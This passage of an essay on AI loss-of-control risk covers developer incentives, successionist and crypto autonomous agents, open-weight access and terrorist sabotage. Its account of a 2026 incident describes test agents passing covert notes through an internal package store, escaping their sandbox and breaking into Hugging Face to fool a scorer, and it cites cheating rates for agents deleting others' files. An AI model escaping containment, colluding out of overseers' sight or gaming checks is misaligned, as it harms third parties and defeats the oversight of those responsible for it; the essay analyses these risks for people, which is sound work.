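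*The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), which Sutton wrote with two colleagues, sets out twelve steps toward an agent that learns continually from experience, and none of them is about human oversight. This is consistent with thinking oversight unnecessary, but many research plans by people who don't want AI to replace humans also leave it out.

Quiet neglect would be hard to detect, since an engineer could blame a skipped safety test on a deadline. Successionism may also influence money and politics more than code. According to Vox, Verdon's company is trying to build the world's most efficient computers, and technology leaders sympathetic to successionism have gained influence with the Trump administration. Cheaper computing and weaker regulation could make control harder, but many people want them for commercial reasons.

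The clearest examples of AI built to resist human control come from the cryptocurrency projects. Their developers used sealed chips so that nobody could take over an agent's accounts. The developers' stated reasons were decentralisation, art and the study of artificial life, and human extinction does not seem to have been among them.

### The case for letting AI run free

Supporters of independent agents value openness, meaning systems that no company or government can close. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes agents that have identities independent of any human operator, own assets, and trade with people as equals in a market anyone can enter. Bitcoin and free software also began as experiments, and supporters like the fact that nobody could easily take them back afterwards.

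Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, shares much of this outlook, so his objections carry some weight. He told Sigil that distancing AI from human feedback is bad for the world, and that at present it means "generating slop instead of solving useful problems for people". CryptoRank's *‘This is wrong,’ Vitalik Buterin slams Web4 vision of superintelligent AI* also reports his complaint that the project depends on large technology companies' infrastructure, which undermines its claim to be decentralised. COAI Research's *Position* connects Automaton with gradual disempowerment, the worry that people will lose influence little by little as AI takes over what they do.

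One moral argument against controlling AI is that if digital minds have experiences and interests, permanent human control could amount to slavery. This argument deserves an answer even from people who find successionism repellent, because nobody knows for certain whether future systems will be conscious. But the existing projects would give such minds little freedom. Automaton's agents must find paying work or stop existing, and Spore.fun's had to push up the price of a meme coin within days. Uncertainty about consciousness also favours waiting, because people can free a controlled AI later if they decide it deserves freedom, but may be unable to recall one that has spread across the internet.

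Some supporters argue that early releases make everyone safer, because weak agents reveal problems while the damage is still small. Spore.fun offers some support for this, since Hu and Rong saw snipers, poisoned memories and dependence on X affect the agents, and doubt that such behaviour would have appeared in a closed simulation. But the developers had a kill switch, so learning this did not require giving up control. The experiment also exposed members of the public to possible losses on coins that agents had issued, and Hu and Rong question whether those people understood the risk.

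Ball makes a different case for tolerating some independent agents, though he does not welcome them. He thinks they will arrive whatever the law says, and that a complete ban would drive them into crime, much as prohibition did with the drug trade. He would rather identify agents and let the law-abiding ones work. Any agent that must earn money to keep running has an incentive to commit crimes. Qu and colleagues warn that even one with a harmless purpose could drift into fraud if fraud paid better.

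His argument is stronger against a total ban than against trying to limit the number of agents. Qu and colleagues also think central control cannot rule out self-sovereign agents, but they accept that it would make them less common. Fewer agents would mean fewer chances for one to find a way to grow faster than people could shut it down. Even if someone will eventually release a swarm, that doesn't excuse the person who releases the first one, because the delay before someone else did it could give people time to prepare.

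## How does a developer who wants control come to lose it?

A developer can want control of its AI and still take too large a risk of losing it, either because other people would bear most of the harm or because it underestimates the risk. If several developers could each take the same dangerous step, the one that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to do so. The best-documented case is from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing spent days inside another company's computers before OpenAI noticed.

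### When other people bear the loss

Suppose a developer gains 10 from deploying an AI system if it keeps control and loses 90 if it doesn't. (The numbers here and in the following examples are illustrative.) By the earlier formula, B / (B + L), the developer expects to gain from deploying at any risk below 10%. Now suppose the world would also gain 10 if the developer keeps control, but would lose 9,990 if it doesn't. The highest risk the world should accept is 10 / (10 + 9,990), or 0.1%. A developer that correctly estimates the risk at 5% and deploys is acting in its own interests, but it is taking fifty times as much risk as the world should accept.

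The same gap affects decisions about safety measures. A measure that cuts the risk from 4% to 2% is worth 2 to the developer (0.02 × 100) and 200 to the world (0.02 × 10,000). If it costs 3, a self-interested developer will refuse it.

The example may be unfair to developers, because other people also benefit from new technology. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators keep only about 2% of the value their innovations create for society. If that held for AI, the world would gain about 500 when the developer gained 10, and the world's limit would rise to nearly 5%. But a safer system would still provide most of those benefits later, so the relevant gain is only what the world would lose by waiting. The loss could also be much larger than 9,990 if it includes everyone who would otherwise have lived.

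### The dangerous valley

With the original numbers, any risk between 0.1% and 10% gives the developer a reason to deploy a system that the world would be better off without. Guest and colleagues call this range the dangerous valley, and safety research can move a system into it. Suppose a system has a 12% risk, so its developer doesn't deploy it and nobody gains or loses. Researchers then find a way to cut the risk to 4%. The developer now expects to gain 10 − 100 × 0.04, or 6, and deploys the system. The world's expected payoff is 10 − 10,000 × 0.04, a loss of 390, so the world is worse off than when the system was too risky to deploy. If the researchers had cut the risk to 0.05%, the world's expected gain would have been 5.

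Once in the valley, the developer has little reason to leave it, because cutting the risk from 4% to 0.1% is worth 390 to the world but only 3.9 to the developer. The same problem can arise before deployment, since a sufficiently capable model might be dangerous during training or testing.

The argument assumes that the developer would not have deployed the system at a 12% risk. A developer that wrongly believed the risk was 1% would have deployed it anyway, so cutting the true risk to 4% would reduce the expected harm by two thirds. The valley is therefore mainly a problem with selfish developers who understand the risk. Guest and colleagues recommend continuing safety research despite the valley and combining it with rules such as licensing, so that a regulator could block a deployment that was too risky for society.

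### When the developer misjudges the risk

A developer that underrates the risk may refuse even measures that would serve its own interests. With the same stakes, a developer that puts the risk at 0.1% values halving it at 0.0005 × 100, or 0.05, so it would turn down a measure that did this at a cost of 0.1. If the true risk is 4%, halving it is worth 2 to the developer and 200 to the world.

Good evidence could correct the mistake, but some evidence is misleading. Guest and colleagues describe a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its gripper between the object and the camera, which fooled the people evaluating it. A more capable AI might fool people deliberately.

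Successful safety work can also mislead people if it makes today's systems look safe but would fail on stronger ones. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. Guest and colleagues think Microsoft could have used existing training methods to make the chatbot less hostile, but that the world may have been better off because it didn't. The episode made more people aware of the problem and did little harm. Developers also benefit from looking safe, so they may publicise research that helps their reputation more than it improves safety.

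### The unilateralist's curse

Unselfish developers whose judgment is right on average can still cause a disaster if each can act alone. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016).

To see how it works, suppose several developers could each release the same kind of AI system, and all of them care only about the good of the world. Each estimates the value of a release to the world, with some random error, and goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. Suppose the true value is below zero by one standard deviation, a measure of the typical size of the errors. A developer will then go ahead only if its error is more than one standard deviation on the optimistic side. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the chance of that is 16%, and the chance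 that the developer holds back is 84%. If there are n developers and their errors are independent, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.84 multiplied by itself n times. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore

1 − 0.84ⁿ

The table gives the results for a release that is harmful by one standard deviation and for one that is harmful by two.

| Developers able to act | Chance of a release, harm of one standard deviation | Chance of a release, harm of two standard deviations |
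|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% |

The last column applies either to a more harmful release or to the original release when developers have better information and make errors half as large. Better information greatly reduces the chance that at least one developer goes ahead, but with twenty developers that chance is still more than one in three.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position defer more to the judgment of the group. To bring the risk from twenty developers down to the 16% that a single developer would pose, each would have to hold back unless its own estimate of its system's value was about 1.4 standard deviations above zero. A developer would sometimes have to shelve a system it sincerely believed would benefit the world, which would be hard for a company with investors.

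Assuming that errors are independent probably exaggerates the problem for AI. Developers read the same research and hire each other's staff, so they are likely to make similar mistakes. If they all made exactly the same error, the chance of a release would stay at 16% regardless of how many developers there were. But if the shared error made them too optimistic, none of them would warn the others.

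### How a race makes this worse

Competition gives developers another reason to go ahead. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses how much effort to put into safety, which slows it down, and the winner's choice determines the chance of disaster. More teams and greater hostility between them can both increase the danger, especially if cutting corners matters more than skill for winning. Surprisingly, the danger also rises when teams know more about each other's progress.

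A rival can raise the risk a developer will accept. Using the earlier numbers, suppose the developer believes that if it holds back, a rival will deploy a similar system with a 10% risk of losing control. By holding back, the developer would gain nothing if the rival kept control and lose 90 if it didn't. The expected value of holding back is therefore −9 instead of zero, so the developer will deploy at any risk below 19%. If the rival reasons the same way and accepts a risk of 19%, the first developer's limit rises to about 27%. Each has less to lose by going ahead because it expects the other to endanger it anyway. A race also leaves less time for testing, which probably makes errors of judgment larger.

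*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that a contest between the United States and China could lead to a race to the bottom on safety. It also argues that China does not yet seem intent on racing to superintelligence. If so, fear of China may be leading American developers to take risks in a race that China has not joined.

American companies also compete with each other. Krueger (2026), in *Rogue AI is already here*, writes that Anthropic, which many people consider the most careful developer, dropped a commitment not to release systems that might cause catastrophic harm, arguing that others were racing ahead. The racing model predicts this kind of reasoning, though Krueger is not a neutral observer, because he campaigns for a global halt to advanced AI development.

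### What AI developers say about the risk

Leading figures at AI companies disagree widely about the danger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a civilisation-level catastrophe at 10 to 25%, according to *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, an online supplement by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In September 2025 Amodei put the chance of things going very badly at 25%. Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, put the chance of annihilation at 20% in a podcast interview in February 2025. But in 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity as nonsense.

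These answers cover different outcomes and mostly come from interviews, so they are a poor guide to the risk each company assigns to its next model. Companies do not always give a number: in August 2026, OpenAI wrote only that its models were reaching a level of capability that could allow a real loss of control.

The high estimates are hard to explain as the kind of misjudgment that leads a developer to ignore safety. If a developer compares going ahead with doing nothing and accepts a 25% risk of losing control, the formula implies that the developer counts the loss as no more than three times the gain. Few people would accept those terms on behalf of humanity. But Amodei and Musk may expect others to build dangerous AI regardless, and think the world would be safer with their own companies in the lead. In that case, they are behaving like developers in a race.

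Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks most of the disagreement about the danger comes from sincere differences in people's assumptions. He finds greed too glib an explanation for low estimates of the danger. People who dismiss it may want money and power, but they have a much stronger interest in staying alive, and many who take it seriously have given up fortunes to work on safety. However, an interest in survival is a weak reason to check one's beliefs if changing them would make little difference to the outcome. An engineer who expects other companies to build the same system may gain nothing personally by worrying about it.

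### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI described the incident in two reports published on 26 August 2026, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* and the more detailed *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The company had been testing how well its models could hack. In a test called ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access.

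But the agents could install software from an internal store called Artifactory. During earlier training, some had started using it to leave notes for each other. The table compares what the agents did in 2026 with OpenAI's response.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left each other messages in Artifactory, then used it to reach the internet | An internal team noticed both activities around 26 May |
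| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to Artifactory | An alert led staff to the test, but they advised that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Blocked the known weaknesses and resumed testing |
| 8–13 July | Set up a new message board, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the attack |
| 13–19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own research systems | Received an alert on 19 July and began stopping the tests |

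Hugging Face hosts other people's AI models and datasets. Agents ran code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew who was responsible, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026).

METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, with about 700 joining the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They had already worked out how to produce the hidden codes, but believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer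 worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version did not make that check, so the agents gained nothing by continuing.

OpenAI clearly wanted control, and most of its errors look like misjudgments. On 27 June its staff already knew that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the leaders who dealt with the failure eight days later did not grasp its significance. A company has no single p, or estimate of the risk, because staff can see a warning sign that never reaches the people who decide whether to continue.

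OpenAI also seems to have misdiagnosed the problem. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, it explains that it first saw the incident mainly as a security issue and only later recognised how far it came from models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. After the July failure, staff fixed the weaknesses that the agents had exploited, but the agents still had the same reasons to look for new ones. OpenAI's training had probably strengthened their habit of looking for weaknesses, since agents sometimes earned rewards by tampering with their surroundings.

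OpenAI had already built monitors that scan the reasoning that models write out as they work, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Monitoring uses computing power, but OpenAI would almost certainly have paid for it if it had expected its agents to attack another company's computers. This suggests that OpenAI thought the risk was very small.

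OpenAI's mistake harmed both Hugging Face and OpenAI itself. Hugging Face had its systems compromised through a test it had no part in. OpenAI, which described the incident as a "warning shot", paused some of its training, and in late August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

An internal model that OpenAI never intended to release was behind most of the attack. Deciding whether to deploy it would therefore have come too late, as Guest and colleagues' point about training and testing implies. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that Europe's incident-reporting rules may not cover such a model.

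People can lose control of an AI even if it does not rebel. For eleven days OpenAI neither predicted nor steered what its agents were doing, and some of them continued after noting in their reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was probably unauthorised. Some experts still think talk of a rogue AI is misleading. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said the agent had done what it was asked and had simply cheated. He said this the day after OpenAI first disclosed its role, before the details were public. He was right that the agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing suggests that they wanted to harm anyone.

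There is little outside evidence about OpenAI's decisions. METR's team spent six days at the company, but OpenAI could remove confidential material and set the scope of the team's work, which did not include how OpenAI handled the warnings. The account of those warnings therefore comes from OpenAI itself, although it is unflattering enough to be fairly credible. It does not show that OpenAI was unusually careless, since other companies also disclosed escapes that summer, and more may have missed theirs or not disclosed them.

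### How often models cheat

Tests of finished models allow a rough comparison between companies. In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

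Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported that several open-weight models were also among the worst.

These results measure models, so they are only indirect evidence of how careful the companies are. One Google model cheated in 8% of runs and another in more than 60%, but Google was probably not eight times as careful with the first. OpenAI had the lowest rate less than five months after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The low rate may reflect the training it introduced in response, but a different model led the attack, and it was running with fewer safeguards. A company could also train its models not to cheat and still be careless about where it tests them.

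However, a high rate of cheating is some evidence about a company's choices. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in every one of AISI's capability evaluations. According to CyberScoop, AISI's researchers found no link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated, and they attributed the cheating to training methods. If they are right, developers can reduce cheating, and a company that releases a model with a very high rate has failed to notice the problem, failed to fix it or decided to tolerate it.

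### Are reckless developers also incompetent?

Recklessness would matter much less if careless developers were always too incompetent to build a dangerous AI. There is some reason to hope they are, since building a powerful AI takes careful engineering and customers don't want agents that delete their files. In Gray Swan's tests, the seven models with the lowest cheating rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which are also among the most technically advanced developers.

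Yudkowsky and Soares reply that cutting corners often helps a company compete. From 2008 to 2015, Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people, after managers had downplayed flaws they knew about in a flight control system. Yudkowsky and Soares blame both cases on pressure to bring high-performance products to market sooner and more cheaply than competitors. Both companies were and still are giants of demanding industries.

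The examples show that a reckless company can be competent. Volkswagen needed skilled engineers to make its cars behave differently during a test, and Boeing could build an aircraft that was excellent in most respects but had one fatally flawed system. But Yudkowsky and Soares chose two companies that survived. A test of whether recklessness usually helps would also have to count the companies that cut corners and failed, most of which have been forgotten.

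Boeing's position was also closer to an AI developer's than Volkswagen's was. Volkswagen deceived regulators about pollution that mostly harmed other people, so it is an example of a company passing losses on to others, and it did not lose control of its cars. Boeing had every reason to want its aircraft to be safe and still took too large a risk with an automated system.

The emissions scandal eventually cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion, and US regulators grounded Boeing's 737 MAX for twenty months. These cases suggest that markets and governments punish recklessness, but only after the damage is done. Volkswagen got away with cheating for about seven years. A reckless AI company might likewise stay ahead for years before it faced any consequences, and if it had permanently lost control of its AI by then, punishment could not reverse that.

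Evidence from AI companies also suggests that reckless developers can be technically capable. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a July 2025 headline reporting that xAI had won a contract with the US Department of Defense, at a time when its chatbot had been identifying itself as Adolf Hitler. More than a year later, xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in about half of its runs in Gray Swan's tests. The model with the highest cheating rate came from Google, a technically capable company. So it is reasonable to hope that a reckless group like Aum, whose leaders ignored their own failed tests, will also be incompetent, but there is little reason to hope this of a large company.

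Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even the careful companies are reckless, because nobody using modern methods could build a superintelligence without causing a catastrophe. Their examples from other industries don't support the claim about modern methods. Differences in care between companies hardly matter if that claim is true, but could decide the outcome if it is false.

### Do developers overrate the danger?

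Developers might also err in the opposite direction. Many of the sceptics Nielsen describes find it implausible that a superintelligence would turn against people. Others expect people to deal with problems as they arise, as they have with thousands of earlier inventions, this time with help from superintelligent AI. Nielsen accepts that this approach has usually worked and thinks it will continue to work in the short term, but he objects that AI may advance too quickly for institutions to keep up.

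If the sceptics are right, a developer that overestimates the risk could deprive people of benefits. One that put the risk at 12% when it was 0.05% would keep a useful system off the market, and in the earlier example the world would lose 5.

Paying too much for safety measures is a less serious mistake, because self-interested developers otherwise pay too little. Suppose the true risk is 0.1% but a developer believes it is 4%. The developer will pay up to 2 to halve the risk. Halving it is actually worth only 0.05 to the developer, but it is worth 5 to the world, so society still gains.

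Even if most developers are too pessimistic, one of them may still go ahead with a harmful release. In the earlier example of twenty unselfish developers and a release that is harmful by one standard deviation, if all of them are biased towards caution by one standard deviation, the chance that someone goes ahead falls from 97% to 37%. That is still more than twice the chance with one unbiased developer.

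## Could such actors obtain an AI dangerous enough to matter?

No apocalyptic group or lone attacker on record could have paid to train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. But because developers publish models for download, almost anyone with some technical skill and a few thousand dollars can now run one about as good as the best models of three to seven months earlier. None of these downloadable models seems able to cause a global catastrophe by itself, so the risk depends largely on how long that remains true and whether defenders can stay ahead.

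### Training a frontier model

A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to *The finances of AI* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Developers can rent computing power instead, but that is also expensive. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. That total presumably includes serving customers, so training a single model costs less. But Aum Shinrikyo's entire fortune of about $1 billion would have covered nine days of Anthropic's spending, or about three weeks after adjusting for inflation.

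Only a few companies and governments can spend this much. Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Nearly everyone with enough money to spend wants to keep control of their AI, so the main danger from them is recklessness. A successionist billionaire might be an exception, but would need a large team of engineers who either shared the belief or did not know about the plan.

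Matching a leading AI model costs far less than building it first. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. That is less than a tenth of its much rougher estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, released five months earlier. Yet Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch AI's index of overall capability, and GPT-5 scores 150. If a rented chip costs $2 an hour and does 400 trillion useful calculations a second, training Kimi K2.5 would have cost about $8 million. That figure excludes salaries, data and failed experiments, and a group would also need people with the right expertise. However, Moonshot published the model, so a group able to repeat the work would have no reason to do so.

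### Running an open-weight model

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, or weights. Developers of closed models keep the weights private. Several studies have estimated how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag from the day a public closed model first reached the same score. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. Three other studies estimate the gap in hacking ability: AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and CAISI (2026). CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, also measured overall capability.

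| Source | Date | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Overall capability | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Overall capability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Overall capability | 3 months |

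The true gap is probably somewhat longer. Most of these estimates use the release dates of closed models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. Open-weight models may also do better on familiar tests than on new ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. However, AISI thinks its method slightly underrates open-weight models. It had measured a lag of six to ten months on hacking through most of 2025, so by its measure the gap has narrowed.

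These models are cheap to run. In one AISI test, a model has to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. A long attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two being open-weight models. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, but it stalled roughly a third of the way through, and no one was defending the network.

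Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, a later model in the same family, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

The cost of such work is falling quickly. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has dropped by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of five- to tenfold a year. A job that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year at Roodman's rate, or $200 at the slowest rate. Roodman's benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill, so the price of hacking may fall at a different speed. Within about a year, people may not need to rent computers at all, because the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail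 the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

Someone with their own copy of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't see how they use it or take it back. AISI describes the resulting risk of misuse as persistent and irreversible. US law offers little protection. Mozilla reports that Washington debated banning open weights in 2026 and decided against it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of new models also leave out open ones.

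A model without safeguards can still be controllable, and may even be more obedient to the person running it, which suits a terrorist who wants a tool. A person who wants AI to answer to nobody would have to give the model a goal, money and access to computers, and then give up control of it. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional, says the cost of computing is the only built-in limit on how far such agents could multiply. Falling prices loosen that limit. If the cost of running an agent of a given ability fell 13-fold in a year, the same income would support 13 times as many copies.

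### Stealing a model

To steal such an AI, a thief would have to break into a developer's systems, copy a very large file without setting off an alarm, and then find enough powerful chips to run it. National intelligence services are probably best placed to do this, and almost all of them would want to control what they stole. A skilled criminal gang might also manage it and sell the model to someone who didn't want to control it.

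The attack on Hugging Face showed that AI companies' defences are far from perfect. But OpenAI's agents started inside OpenAI's own network and had a lot of computing power, so their success is weak evidence about what an outsider could do.

An actor could steal an unreleased model months before anyone publishes one as capable. This early access matters most to someone who wants to act before defenders have prepared. An apocalyptic group that can wait half a year has much less reason to steal one, since it could probably download a similar model by then.

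### Working inside a developer

Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that if the main obstacle to building a superintelligence is access to a huge data centre, a radicalised computer scientist who works at one becomes a serious threat. Such an insider would need little money, but would have to get hired, stay trusted and act without colleagues noticing.

The closest precedent comes from biology. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei names Bruce Ivins, the US biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the 2001 anthrax letters. Ivins's job gave him access to the kind of dangerous strain that Aum never obtained.

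Depending on their role, an insider at an AI company might copy a model, weaken its safeguards or switch off the systems that monitor it. It is unclear how often the company would notice. OpenAI took days to notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and a careful human who knew where the monitors were might stay hidden for longer. Of these groups, successionists are the most likely to hold such jobs already, although nobody has documented one doing any of this.

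### Using a commercial service

Subscribing to a commercial service is the easiest way to use the newest released models, and the developer's own safeguards are the main barrier. Amodei says Anthropic trains its models to refuse certain requests and also runs classifiers, separate programs that detect and block output related to biological weapons. In some models the classifiers account for nearly 5% of the cost of answering users. Amodei calls the classifiers highly robust but concedes that people can trick any model into ignoring its training.

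Not every company has such classifiers, and Amodei worries that competition will tempt companies to drop them to save money. A developer that sells access can at least improve its defences after an attack, ban a customer or withdraw the model.

Users of a commercial service get access to a very capable assistant, but the model itself stays on the developer's machines. If the safeguards fail, this access may be enough for someone planning an attack. It is a poor basis for an AI that nobody controls, which is one of Automaton's weaknesses.

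### Three ways terrorists could cause a catastrophe

A capable AI does not by itself give anyone the means to destroy civilisation. Kallenborn and Ackerman group the ways terrorists could cause human extinction or global collapse into three categories.

In a direct attack, terrorists cause the catastrophe themselves or provoke others into it. They might release an engineered disease or a superintelligence, or trick nuclear-armed states into a war. All of these require extraordinary skill, and provoking a war is also unreliable because leaders might not react as the terrorists hoped.

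Terrorists could instead sabotage a defence against another danger. Kallenborn and Ackerman imagine a sympathiser inside a space agency ruining a mission to deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. The group could then wipe out humanity without directly hurting anyone. Such sabotage takes only modest skill, but it fails unless the danger is close and nobody has time to repair the damage.

Finally, terrorists with smaller aims could make a catastrophe more likely by accident. An attack might alarm a government so much that it neglected other dangers or banned research it later needed. In Kallenborn and Ackerman's most relevant example, a state hurriedly removes safeguards from a superintelligence to hunt down a terrorist group, and the superintelligence becomes the threat. The terrorists in this case would not need an AI of their own.

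Kallenborn and Ackerman judged in 2023 that success was extremely unlikely in the near to medium term, mainly because of these difficulties. Ackerman told Stone that it was "not something that I would lose sleep over at the moment". They based this judgment on reasoning about motives, skills and circumstances, and they describe their comparison of the three pathways as preliminary. There have been no past successes to check the judgment against.

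### What has changed since 2023

Nobody has built a superintelligence yet, so a terrorist could not release an AI that outperforms people at everything. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

But Kallenborn and Ackerman mostly considered what it would take to create such a system. They thought terrorists would struggle if it required a massive data centre and would find it easier if it required only a laptop. Since then, building a leading model has come to require larger data centres than ever, while a model only a year behind may run on a home computer. If a superintelligence followed the same pattern, a terrorist could wait for someone to publish one instead of building it. Its developer might decide that publishing it was too dangerous, though, and most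 of the leading American models are already closed.

They also assumed that attackers would need far more expertise than typical terrorist groups have. AI can now supply some of that expertise, as they warned it might. Amodei writes that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested its models were perhaps doubling or tripling the chance of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons. This is a company's estimate of its own product, and a tiny chance would still be tiny after doubling. But the models it covers are more than a year older than today's.

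Sabotage has become more relevant since 2023, when Ackerman found it reassuring that saboteurs must wait for some other threat to appear, such as a dangerous asteroid, which is rare. AI developers now rely every day on safeguards to contain agents, which sometimes try to get round them. If future models would cause a catastrophe without those safeguards, a saboteur would no longer have to wait for a rare opportunity.

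A saboteur needs much less skill than a group building its own weapon, because somebody else does the building. The group has to get every step right, which Aum never managed in biology. Kallenborn and Ackerman thought that removing the safeguards around a superintelligence would take more technical understanding than disrupting a summit, but that many terrorist groups or even individuals could acquire it. That may be too pessimistic, since they do not discuss how well a developer would guard such a system. Several independent safeguards would also make sabotage much harder. If a saboteur had a one in ten chance of defeating each of three, the chance of defeating them all would be one in a thousand.

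Their warning that terrorists would ignore safety guidance holds for open-weight models. On a commercial service, however, the developer applies the safeguards and the user cannot simply opt out, so in this one respect the situation is better than they expected.

### Do motive and ability rarely meet?

People who want to kill on a huge scale are seldom able to, which has long given everyone else some protection. Amodei argues that people with the ability may even be less likely to have the motive. Someone who could release a plague probably has years of education, a disciplined character and a promising career, and therefore a lot to lose. Ted Kaczynski, a mathematician who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, is famous partly because it is so unusual for someone that capable to want to kill.

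Some illustrative numbers show why AI could change this. Suppose that one person in ten million wants to cause a global catastrophe, and that one in 100,000 has the skill. Among eight billion people, 800 would have the motive and 80,000 the skill. If the two were unrelated, the expected number of people with both would be

8,000,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.008

so there would probably be nobody. If AI assistance gave the skill to one person in a hundred, the expected number would rise to eight, without anyone becoming more malicious. A negative correlation would make the first figure even smaller, and AI would then remove more of the existing protection. Amodei's fear is that an AI could raise a "disturbed loner" to the level of a trained virologist.

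He thinks the best objection is that people may not use an ability just because they have it. Most lone attackers are unpredictable, and few have the patience for a project lasting months, even with an AI guiding them. A disease might infect its maker, cannot easily target particular people, and does not fit the military fantasies that many violent people have. In the example above, if only one in twenty had the patience, the expected number would fall from eight to 0.4.

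Amodei finds this "very flimsy protection to rely on" because the motives of disturbed people can change, ideological terrorists such as the 11 September hijackers plan patiently, and such a motive needs to lead to action only once. He thinks an attack probably wouldn't happen as soon as it became widely possible, but he worries about the total risk across millions of people over several years.

The evidence partly supports both sides. People who score high on the need for chaos tend to have less self-control, which fits the objection, but Aum kept trying for five years, which fits the reply. The strength of the objection also depends on how much work the attacker still has to do. If an AI only gives advice, the attacker must still do months of work, but an AI that can carry out a long project by itself needs little more than an instruction, so attackers' lack of patience would protect people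 much less.

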